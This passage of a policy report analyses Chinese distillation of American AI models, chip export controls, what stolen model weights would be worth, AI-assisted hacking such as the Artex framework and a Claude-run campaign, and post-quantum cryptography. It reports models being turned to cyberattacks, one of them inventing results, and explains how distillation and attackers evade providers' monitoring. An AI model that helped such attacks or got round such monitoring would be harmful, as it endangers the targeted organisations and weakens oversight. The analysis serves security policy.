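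China's progress has several other explanations. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more of them now stay there to work. It also credits DeepSeek with getting unusually good results from few chips. Chinese companies have American chips too, some of them smuggled. Chinese models tend to come closest to American ones on scientific and coding tests and lag further behind on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern, since answers to coding problems are easy to collect and learn from, but so could a decision to work on the skills that customers pay for.

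Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security, and 80,000 Hours puts the present gap at six and a half months. If distillation alone were enough to catch up, the gap should have shrunk considerably after late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began, but it has hardly changed. Without distillation, however, the gap might have grown, because American companies have had far more computing power.

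ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers gain about seven months by following American ones. This is a rough upper limit on the gain from distillation, because it also includes what they gain from reading published research, seeing which products work and stealing secrets. If distillation accounted for half of the seven months, stopping every campaign would add three or four months to the American lead. That would be valuable to anyone who thinks every month counts, but Chinese companies would still make most of their progress in other ways. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development therefore goes further than the public evidence supports.

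These estimates also leave out the benefit China gets from ordinary use of American models. Alibaba used Claude to help build the systems in which it trains its models, and MiniMax used Anthropic's coding assistant for its internal software. Anthropic also found a person in China using Claude to write briefings on microwave weapons, apparently for senior Party, military or security officials. Such use helps China as it would help any customer, by speeding up work, and doesn't require training a model on Claude's outputs.

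### Why guarding the weights does not help

The defences for model weights stop people from copying the file that contains them. Distillation doesn't require that file, because it uses the answers the model gives to users. A laboratory could therefore reach the highest security level and still lose as much to distillation as before if it kept selling the same service.

A limit on outgoing data tight enough to prevent copying on Alibaba's scale would also cut off paying customers. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters fill about one terabyte. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained only 1,000 tokens of four bytes, the text would total about 0.6 terabytes. At Lambert's much higher estimate per exchange, it would total between 6 and 15 terabytes, so Alibaba may have received more data in answers than the weights contain.

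The individual accounts don't have to look unusual either. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. That is a lot for a person but normal for a business that has built Claude into its software.

Controlling who gets answers and how much those answers reveal does help. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. Stronger safeguards also made Zhipu give up on copying Fable's hacking skills, but its researchers turned instead to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. One company's defences may therefore only shift the copying to a competitor, unless the laboratories improve their defences together and share what they know.

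Sharing information about these campaigns is difficult. A Chinese company can spread its requests over a laboratory's own service, several cloud providers and intermediaries, so that each sees only part of the campaign. CNAS points out that Amazon promises its cloud customers not to show their questions and answers to the companies that made the models. That promise is valuable to a hospital or a bank, but it also means that Anthropic may see little of what people ask Claude through Amazon.

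The agencies recommend that companies quietly give worse answers to customers they suspect of distillation. This would spoil the training data without prompting the culprits to open new accounts. But a company will sometimes suspect the wrong people. If it had 10 million customers and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, 10,000 innocent customers would get worse answers without knowing why. Some might rely on those answers to fix security flaws or check medical research.

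Closing accounts has limits. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group. A company that buys transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, as SenseTime does, may not need an account.

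## What a stolen model is worth to a country short of chips

A Chinese company that distils Claude gets Claude's answers from Anthropic's computers. If it had Claude's weights instead, it would have to produce the answers on its own chips, and China has far fewer chips than the United States. Some people conclude that a stolen model would do China little good, while others think the shortage is the best reason to steal one.

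### How far behind Chinese models are

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that researchers put the gap at about three to six months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. But Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, and it compared open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones.

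The gap may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November 2026, suggested that it could reach nine months because Chinese companies were losing access to both rented chips and American models' reasoning. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do badly, so not all of that difference is new.

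General scores can also hide a larger gap in a particular skill. When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 in July, it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated break-in on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

These comparisons mostly measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. A thief would care more about how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much new models speed up research. Epoch also dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models, so someone who stole one might gain nine months instead of seven.

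### Sixteen to one, or seven to one

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress found that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese laboratories, counting chips that the Chinese ones rent abroad. 80,000 Hours applies the figure to the two countries as a whole, although it compares only laboratories.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. The ratio between laboratories matters more for who can train the best model, but a government that wanted to run a stolen model could take chips from any company in the country, so the national ratio is more relevant to theft by a state.

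China cannot close the gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which China cannot make in large quantities. By 2028, the performance of each chip will matter more than the supply of memory. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic supply that year, it would produce only about 11% as much AI compute as Nvidia.

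### Export controls and the ways around them

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The US and the Netherlands also block sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Since December 2024, American rules have also covered the fast memory used in AI chips.

Washington has since relaxed the controls on one important chip, Nvidia's H200. It approved sales to China in January 2026, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August (James,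 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US is thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

No reliable public total exists for H200 shipments, which could rise quickly. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029.

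Smugglers have brought in many more chips than the H200 licences have so far. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute the country had. (The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit.) Epoch made two estimates and combined them:

- Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or left the legal supply chain. After allowing for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody detected, Epoch got a median of about 530,000.
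- Multiplying the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles gave about 700,000.

The 90% range for the combined estimate is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Most of the alleged volume comes from two cases. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. Malaysia began requiring export permits after the United States threatened to restrict its chip supply, and 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%.

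Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. Tencent had a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance used a cluster in Norway. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, the total amount rented is unknown because cloud companies do not publish it.

Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. The rule also covers data centres that train models and then supply them to Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant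 Computing Power* (2026). Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, until about 17 February 2027, so it is too early to know how well the rule works. Zhipu has reportedly already delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips.

### How many copies China could run

Whoever steals a trained model needs computation only to run it, which takes much less than training it. As a rule of thumb, training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing one afterwards, because training also calculates how to adjust the weights. The computation used to train a model on 30 trillion tokens would therefore be enough to produce about 90 trillion tokens with the finished model.

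Kimi K3 is a useful stand-in for a stolen model because it is close to the frontier and its weights are public. The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, all of which must fit in the memory of the chips running the model. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory, so 11 of them could just hold the weights, with little room left for the computation itself. Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for running one copy. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, specify at least eight of Nvidia's much more powerful GB300s, and more for heavy traffic.

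The table shows how many complete copies of a model different stocks of chips could run. The last column covers a stolen model much larger than Kimi K3.

| Accelerators available | 8 per copy | 64 per copy | 256 per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 93 | 11 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 156 | 39 |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 1,562 | 390 |

At 64 accelerators per copy, 100,000 accelerators can run about 1,560 copies of the model. This assumes that every chip is suitable, working and available, and that the thief's engineers can get the model to work on hardware it may not have been designed for.

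China could assemble 100,000 H100-equivalents if the government made it a priority. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that the country had around two million at the end of 2025, so this would take about 5% of the total. One Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

Each copy can also work on many tasks at once. If each handled 100 tasks and wrote 50 tokens a second for every task, the 1,560 copies would handle 156,000 tasks at a time and produce about 670 billion tokens a day. The real speed could easily be several times higher or lower, depending on the model and the chips.

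### What those copies could do

Hacking would need only a small fraction of the country's chips. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that the best public models completed more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, with a full attempt costing about £65. If an attempt took five hours, one copy of a model running 100 attempts at a time could make 480 a day.

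One real campaign suggests that hackers using a stolen model would run short of people before they ran short of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results, so the hackers had to check its findings. A thousand more copies would have given them far more to check. The extra copies would also have made the campaign easier to detect, because current models tend to leave many traces when they attack. An intelligence agency would probably find a few copies of a much better model more useful than thousands of copies of a mediocre one.

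The chip shortage therefore does almost nothing to prevent the use of a stolen model for hacking. Even under the rental rule, Chinese companies do not need a licence to rent enough chips in a foreign data centre to run about 11 copies, although an agency with a stolen model would be foolish to run it on someone else's computers.

Producing training data would need more chips, but not for long. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude averaged as many tokens as Lambert estimated for the campaigns disclosed in February, they would contain roughly 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. The 1,560 copies could produce that much in two to six days, and 5,000 accelerators could in six to 16 weeks. The thief would also get the model's full reasoning. Producing training data could be the most valuable use of stolen weights for a Chinese AI company, because it would also improve the company's next model.

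AI research is different because ideas have to be tested. If the stolen model could do research by itself, 10,000 of the 100,000 accelerators could run about 15,600 tasks at once. But the other 90,000 would have to run the experiments those automated researchers proposed, and most of the proposals would presumably have to wait. An American laboratory with the same model and 16 times as many chips could test 16 times as much. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that a stolen model would let China start its own intelligence explosion on roughly equal terms, though the theft would still be a serious problem if China had enough chips to get started.

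Offering the model to the public would take the most chips. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users. If one in a thousand were waiting for an answer at any moment, ByteDance would need 3,800 copies of the model, or about 243,000 accelerators. That would be about an eighth of China's compute at the end of 2025, and AI agents that work for hours would need far more. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues more generally that when countries have equally good models, the one with less compute can't use its model as widely at home or sell as much AI abroad.

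### Whether a shortage of chips discourages theft

The shortage reduces what China could do with a stolen model, but it also makes training a comparable model much harder. Suppose an American laboratory trains its best model using a tenth of its chips for a year. A Chinese laboratory with a sixteenth as many chips would need all of them for about 19 months to train the same model, which would be out of date by then. If it stole the model instead, it could use those chips for something else.

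Both sides of this argument are partly right, because they are making different comparisons. China's shortage of chips makes a stolen model worth less to it, but also makes the alternative to stealing one much worse. A government deciding whether to approve an operation will compare those two options.

Stealing weights will become relatively more attractive if the rental rule succeeds or if distillation gets harder. Attempts at theft will therefore probably increase after export controls become stricter. This is not a good reason to abandon the controls, since they also limit what a thief can do with the weights.

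A thief could also distill a stolen model into a smaller one that needs fewer chips to run but performs less well. On the version of the Artificial Analysis index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below. A country short of chips might use the full model for its most important work and the distilled one for everything else.

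### Whether stolen insights would be worth more

Algorithmic insights could be especially valuable to a country short of chips, because they let laboratories do more with each chip. If better algorithms triple what a chip can do each year, Chinese laboratories that gained seven months of American insights they did not already have could do almost twice as much with the same chips. The effective gap between the laboratories would fall from 16:1 to about 8:1.

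That would narrow the gap a lot but not close it. Closing it would take about two and a half years of insights that China lacked, and Chinese models are nowhere near that far behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes having a tenth of a competitor's compute as a huge handicap, partly because it makes experiments harder to run. Insights don't entirely remove that handicap, because engineers need experiments to adapt a borrowed method to their own models.

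The value of stolen material also depends on who steals it. Hackers want a working model now and would have no use for a document about training methods. A company planning its next three models would probably prefer the methods, especially any that let a finished model run on fewer chips. If a new technique halved the number of chips per copy, the same 100,000 accelerators would run 3,125 copies instead of 1,562, and the improvement would carry over to later models.

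But an insight produces nothing until someone uses compute to apply it, while weights are useful immediately. For a country with as few chips as China, a single theft of weights is probably more valuable than a single theft of insights for the first few months. Over several years, continuing access to a laboratory's research would probably be worth more.

### How quickly a stolen model loses value

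A stolen model gives China an advantage only while it is better than the models Chinese companies have built themselves. Suppose it starts seven months ahead, Chinese developers close the gap by one month each month, and the benefit each month is proportional to the remaining gap. After two months the gap is five months, and the remaining benefit is (5/7)², or about 51% of the original total. If the thief's engineers took those two months to get the model running, they would lose about half its value.

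The value of a stolen model over its lifetime grows with the square of the American lead, so the United States needs to protect its models more as its lead lengthens. If the gap were nine months instead of seven, a stolen model would be worth about 65% more. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for an unreleased model would make the gap 11 months, and the model would be worth almost two and a half times as much as at seven.

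The calculation works best for business and research. A hacking model can lose its value faster, because defenders with a similar model can find and fix the flaws it would have exploited, though slow repairs may still leave the thief plenty of targets. The thief's share of the world's computing capacity can also shrink. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so a country whose own capacity did not grow would have seen its share fall by almost four fifths.

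Some dangers of a stolen model hardly fade with time. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon will still be able to do so after ten better models have come out. The risk depends on whether that ability crosses a dangerous threshold, not on how close the model is to the frontier.

A country that relies on copying also tends to remain behind. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites one Chinese outlet's report that he thought distillation could at best keep closing the gap with Claude, and that truly surpassing it would be difficult. The article compares this to the Soviet Union, which copied American chips exactly and stayed in second place. Stolen weights would have the same limitation unless China used them to speed up its own research. Otherwise it would have to keep stealing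 new models, and each attempt would give the laboratory another chance to catch it.

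## Government communications and what a leaked model would expose

Spies could use a stolen model for hacking almost immediately, because hacking needs few chips. American officials' messages are an obvious target, but Chinese hackers were able to read some of them before AI was much help, so the danger from a leak is only what the model would add to what they can already do.

### Channels that were already open

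In late 2024 the US government disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies' networks. Microsoft named the group Salt Typhoon, and American officials link it to China's Ministry of State Security. By the end of that year Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser, had counted nine telecommunications companies among the victims. In August 2025 the FBI said the group had hit at least 200 American organisations and had targets in 80 countries.

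According to the FBI and CISA, the hackers stole records of who had called whom and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics. The hackers also copied information about wiretaps that American courts had ordered. That may have been the worst loss, since a foreign intelligence service could use a list of wiretaps to learn which of its agents the FBI had found.

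The hackers could do this without breaking strong encryption because phone companies can access the content of ordinary calls and text messages that pass through their equipment. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to switch to end-to-end encrypted apps, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. If an official follows this advice, a hacker inside the phone company can intercept the messages but can't read them unless someone is able to break the encryption later.

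In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that Salt Typhoon had also got into e-mail systems used by staff of the House committees on China, foreign affairs, intelligence and the armed services. Investigators had found the intrusion in December, and it was unclear whether the hackers had read the members' own e-mail. AI companies share sensitive information with some of these committees. In early 2026, for example, OpenAI sent the China committee its account of DeepSeek's distillation. A breach of staff e-mail could therefore show Beijing how much the laboratories know about Chinese copying.

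The American response to Salt Typhoon has been mild. The Treasury sanctioned one Chinese company over the hacks in January 2025. That December, the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, to protect its trade truce with Beijing. Salt Typhoon had reportedly targeted Trump's own phone calls during the 2024 campaign. If the government will not risk a trade deal over that, Chinese leaders may doubt that it would do so over a company's files, which would make the threat of sanctions a weaker deterrent to the theft of AI models.

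### Intrusions that AI helps to run

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It is the first well-documented case of Chinese hackers using an American model for much of their work. Anthropic noticed the campaign that September, according to The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China*. The company closed the hackers' accounts and warned the victims.

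Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind the campaign. No independent agency had confirmed this at the time, and the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for its openness but asked how it had identified the group and which agencies the hackers had attacked. Without those answers, outsiders cannot verify most of the account.

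Anthropic later gave the campaign the maximum score of 100 on its own risk scale, even though the hackers used only about as many techniques as a medium-risk group. They were dangerous because of the software they had built around Claude, which let it carry out one stage of an attack after another with little supervision. A state that stole a better model would still need similarly good software to get the most out of it.

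The hackers were running Claude on Anthropic's computers, so Anthropic could see what they were doing and stop them. It could not have done either if they had been running their own copy of the weights. Some attackers have since avoided American companies' monitoring more simply, by using a Chinese model.

### Artex and the breaches of November 2026

Artex, the AI tool in the New York Times report of 4 December 2026, began as a product for defenders. A Chinese engineer released it in July for penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weak points. Artex has no model of its own, so users connect it to an outside one, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The engineer, who said he had no part in the attacks, withdrew Artex in October because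 so many attackers were using it, but copies still circulate.

The FBI said in an alert on 13 November that various attackers had used Artex since at least August, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. One campaign took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another compromised a backup service, giving the attackers access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Hindustan Times' *FBI sounds alarm over AI hacking tool that can breach US networks* notes that this figure is not a count of thefts.

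Some Artex users are linked to China. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, for Artex campaigns against hundreds of organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, CrowdStrike said another group, Vapor Panda, had breached about 140 targets in 11 days. That is roughly 13 a day, which would be difficult for a small team working by hand.

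The table shows what officials have told reporters about the three government breaches. The degrees of confidence for the first two come from Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026).

| System | Reported effect | How sure officials are of a Chinese link |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information | Exposure of unclassified data | Quite confident |
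| The FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database on warrants, fugitives and missing people | A breach of unknown extent | Likely |
| Agriculture Department systems for paying farmers | Outages | Suspected |

The CIA breach seems to have been limited. A source told Starks (2026) that no other systems were at risk (*Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*). But public information can be sensitive once an intelligence agency has collected it. Analysts' searches could show which subjects the agencies are watching and where they have blind spots, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*.

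The loss from the FBI's database could be more serious, because many police forces use it to share information on investigations. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) cites sources who date the attack to 19 November. Nobody has said publicly what the hackers took. A criminal group had already stolen information on FBI employees in September, but police arrested several people over that breach.

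There is good evidence that the CIA and the FBI were breached, but the claims that China was responsible and that Artex was used come mainly from unnamed officials. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's alert did not connect Artex to the government breaches or blame China for them. This omission is only weak evidence against a connection, because the FBI issued the alert six days before the attack on its own database. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation as "politically motivated disinformation".

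The use of Artex in all three attacks is some evidence that China was involved, but anyone could download the tool. The New York Post called it a major sign. Suppose an investigator initially sees a 50% chance that China-linked hackers were responsible for a breach, and thinks such hackers use Artex in 40% of their attacks while others use it in 20%. Finding Artex should raise the investigator's estimate only to about 67%. The officials presumably have other evidence, since they became more confident as they investigated. The attacks could also have come from different hackers using the same tool. Two of CNN's sources said the CIA breach did not appear to be related to the FBI one, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026).

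Nobody has publicly identified the model behind these breaches. When the FBI examined copies of Artex that attackers controlled, it found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, which are cheap, fairly capable and did not visibly resist when a user presented an attack as a test. If the hackers used a Chinese model, as most Artex users do, even perfect security at the American laboratories would not have stopped them. American models may still be involved in such attacks, though. Amazon found attackers using Artex to steal customers' access to commercial AI models, then using that access to power more thefts.

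A stolen frontier model could make a tool like Artex considerably more effective, because it runs on whatever model its user supplies. In the British and American tests of July 2026, the best closed models were much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but the gain in real attacks would depend on the targets. Artex mostly looks for known flaws that the target has not patched, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. A cheap model can often find those, so a better one would matter most against an agency that keeps its software up to date.

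### How encryption could fail

Hackers who cannot get into an official's phone or e-mail account may still be able to record encrypted messages in transit. Whether they can read them depends on how hard the encryption is to break mathematically.

To encrypt messages, two computers usually first agree on a secret key, over a connection that anyone may be recording, and then use the key to scramble what they send. The first step relies on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two enormous prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, depends on this. In its 3,072-bit version, the product has about 925 digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer method, uses smaller numbers and a different hard problem.

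Digital signatures use similar mathematics to show that a message or software update comes from its claimed sender. An attacker who could forge them could pass off malicious software as an official update.

A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with an algorithm known since 1994. Nobody has built one that large, but governments and companies are already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. No one has proved that these problems are hard. People trust them because many good mathematicians have looked for a shortcut and failed. That will be a weaker reason for trust if AI models become better at mathematics than those mathematicians.

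### What the agencies said on 2 December

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that several frontier AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption in use today. It urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. National security systems hold classified information or support military and intelligence work.

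The NSA said that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, it said in a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

Both statements can be true, though they seem to conflict. A threat can be significant even if nobody will be able to carry it out for years, especially if replacing the equipment also takes years. In the joint statement, the agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. That leaves room for a flaw that attackers could exploit tomorrow in one specialised system, or one in every web browser that would take ten years to exploit. The audiences also differed. The NSA was addressing people who guard secrets for decades, while the agencies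 issuing the joint statement also had to avoid frightening bank customers.

The agencies did not name any company or algorithm, or say that anyone had broken any encryption. The claim that one or two companies can now break it therefore goes well beyond what the government has said. So does the claim in National Law Review's *6 Steps Businesses Can Take to Heed Recent Federal Warning* that AI can now get around existing quantum cryptography. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports a better summary from Joseph Hall of the company Quantum Secure Encryption, who said the government was not claiming that encryption was broken.

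Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's technical guidance tells operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites, sign software and underlie cryptocurrencies. The NSA does not currently approve any of those methods for national security systems, so the list may only restate an existing rule. The NSA also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for equipment that cannot yet use the new standards. Officials would be unlikely to recommend this if they expected ordinary computers to break RSA of that size soon. They also left the new post-quantum standards unchanged, which suggests they don't think the discoveries undermine those either.

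This is guesswork based on a document that its writers had good reason to keep vague. If the NSA knew which method was weak, naming it would tell hostile governments where to look. Even confirming that a discovery exists would help them a little, because researchers search harder when they know there is something to find.

### Anthropic's published result

Two days before the warning, Anthropic published a cryptographic discovery, so many people connected the two. The American official quoted in Hindustan Times said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. But the agencies have not said so publicly, and Matishak and Martin thought it unclear whether the warning covered Anthropic's work.

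Anthropic's result concerns lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions, and the standards depend on problems of this sort. They use "structured" lattices, which have extra patterns that make the keys smaller and the calculations faster but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

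Unreleased Claude models found a new theoretical attack on the underlying mathematics, one that would need a quantum computer. Before publishing it, Anthropic showed it to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers. The panel noted that the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*). Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

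Members of the panel told Fortune much the same. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had not improved on the known attacks against the two standards themselves, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. IBM's Vadim Lyubashevsky thought researchers might strengthen the method but said it was still very far from a practical attack.

The result does not justify stopping the migration. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, pointed out that a company that stopped would be left with older methods such as RSA, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. Combining two methods based on different mathematics, as Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended, is a sensible precaution because an attacker has to break both. The combination is somewhat slower, but it protects against an unexpected weakness in either method.

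Anthropic published its method, so cryptographers could check it. Nobody outside the government and the companies can check the private disclosures, which may be anything from another theoretical curiosity to a serious weakness.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can decrypt it. This strategy, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", requires only storage and time. The NSA had warned of it three years earlier in *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), along with CISA and the government's standards institute. American intelligence agencies collect encrypted data in the same way, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

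Whether a message is at risk depends on how long it has to stay secret. Suppose an agency finishes switching to secure encryption in year *M*, an adversary learns to break the old encryption in year *A*, and the agency's secrets matter for *S* years. An adversary that recorded all the agency's messages can then read those sent from year *A* − *S* to year *M* while they still matter. That is *M* + *S* − *A* years of messages, or none if the result is negative. The table applies this formula to two assumed dates for finishing the switch and two assumed dates for the break.

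| How long a message must stay secret | Break in 2035, migration finished in 2030 | Break in 2035, migration finished in 2035 | Break in 2031, migration finished in 2030 | Break in 2031, migration finished in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | None | 2 years | 1 year | 6 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 10 years | 9 years | 14 years |
| 25 years | 20 years | 25 years | 24 years | 29 years |

Migrating early prevents almost all the damage for an agency whose secrets only matter for two years, such as travel plans or a negotiating position. It helps less when an agency must protect a spy's identity for 25 years, because most of the messages at risk already exist and the agency can only stop adding to them. This is why the NSA wants owners of the most sensitive systems to hurry even if a break is ten years away.

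The government has set several deadlines, and Google has recommended one of its own.

| Date | What should change by then | Who set the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems use quantum-resistant algorithms | NSA |
| 2029 | Organisations in general complete the move | Google |
| 2030 | Federal agencies' most important systems exchange keys securely | President Trump's order of June 2026 |
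| 2031 | The same systems use secure digital signatures | The same order |
| 2035 | Federal agencies finish the rest | The same order |

Matishak and Martin and Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* report that the final deadline for the whole transition is still 2035. The Free Press Journal says the June order moved it to 2030, probably confusing it with the earlier deadline for the most important systems.

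Quantum-resistant keys take priority over quantum-resistant signatures because an adversary can record a message today and decrypt it in 2035, while a signature that becomes forgeable in 2035 does no harm until then. Long-lived equipment is an exception because a satellite or a weapon may check its software updates with a method built into a chip, which nobody can change after delivery. The NSA therefore wants buyers to insist on quantum-resistant signatures for such equipment from the start, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

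The NSA also wants "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one cryptographic method for another quickly. This matters more if AI keeps finding weaknesses in these methods, because the new one may also have to be replaced. Agile equipment needs spare memory and processing power for algorithms that do not exist yet, so it costs more, but probably less than buying all the equipment twice.

Rushed upgrades can cause outages. In November the NSA's internal network for classified information went down for a time, during a series of failures that also hit air travel and banks. UNN's *Cyberattack hits CIA unclassified system* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the failures mainly on organisations rushing to replace and update their systems before hackers with AI tools could attack them. Replacing encryption throughout the government is a much bigger change,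 and an agency that rushes it could cut off its own communications, which would do more immediate harm than most spying. Agencies can reduce this risk by first listing where they use vulnerable encryption, a step the NSA recommends and that doesn't disrupt any systems.

### What a thief would gain from the model behind a discovery

CBS News notes that hackers might steal any new code-breaking method the laboratories find. Like other insights, such a method would probably be much easier to steal than the weights of the model used to find it, especially if several companies, government agencies and outside reviewers had copies of the method.

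The model could still be more valuable to a patient thief, because it might find other weaknesses, including in systems that only the thief cares about. But to get a discovery from the weights, Chinese cryptographers would have to know what to ask, run the model for a long time and check many wrong answers. They might also find, as with Anthropic's lattice result, that the attack needs a quantum computer that nobody has. A stolen model would be most dangerous if it had found a method that worked on ordinary computers, but there is no public evidence that any model has.

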